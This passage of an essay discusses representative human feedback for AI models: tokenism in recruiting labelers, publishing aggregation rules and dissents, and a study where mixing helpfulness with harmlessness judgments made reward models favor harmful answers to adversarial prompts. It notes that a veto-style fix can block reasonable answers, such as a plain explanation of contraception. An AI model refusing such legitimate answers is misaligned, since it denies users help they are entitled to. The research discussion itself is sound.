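Recruiting for representation also risks tokenism. A company can recruit 1,500 people from 75 countries, describe its model as globally representative and then take a majority vote. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their project "thin", because people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits it helps to create. They also argue that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". A company could show that it had listened by publishing its rule for combining judgments, how much each group agreed with the result, and the cases in which it overruled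 the sample. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing it to courts that issue one binding decision but also publish dissenting opinions.

Developers will sometimes need to overrule the people they recruit, because those people may want things that a safety rule forbids. Combining safety judgments with other preferences can make a model more likely to favor harmful answers. In data from Anthropic's early assistant project, labelers judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these judgments and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time. Adding the helpfulness judgments raised this to 25%, because harmful answers often did what the user asked.

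They reduced the figure to 13% by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer and using the bottom of the range. This lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness by only two percentage points. It also gives the most critical judgment something like a veto, which could block a reasonable answer that one group dislikes, such as a plain explanation of contraception. A representative sample of people can advise on which objections deserve a veto, but the developer would still be responsible for the decision.
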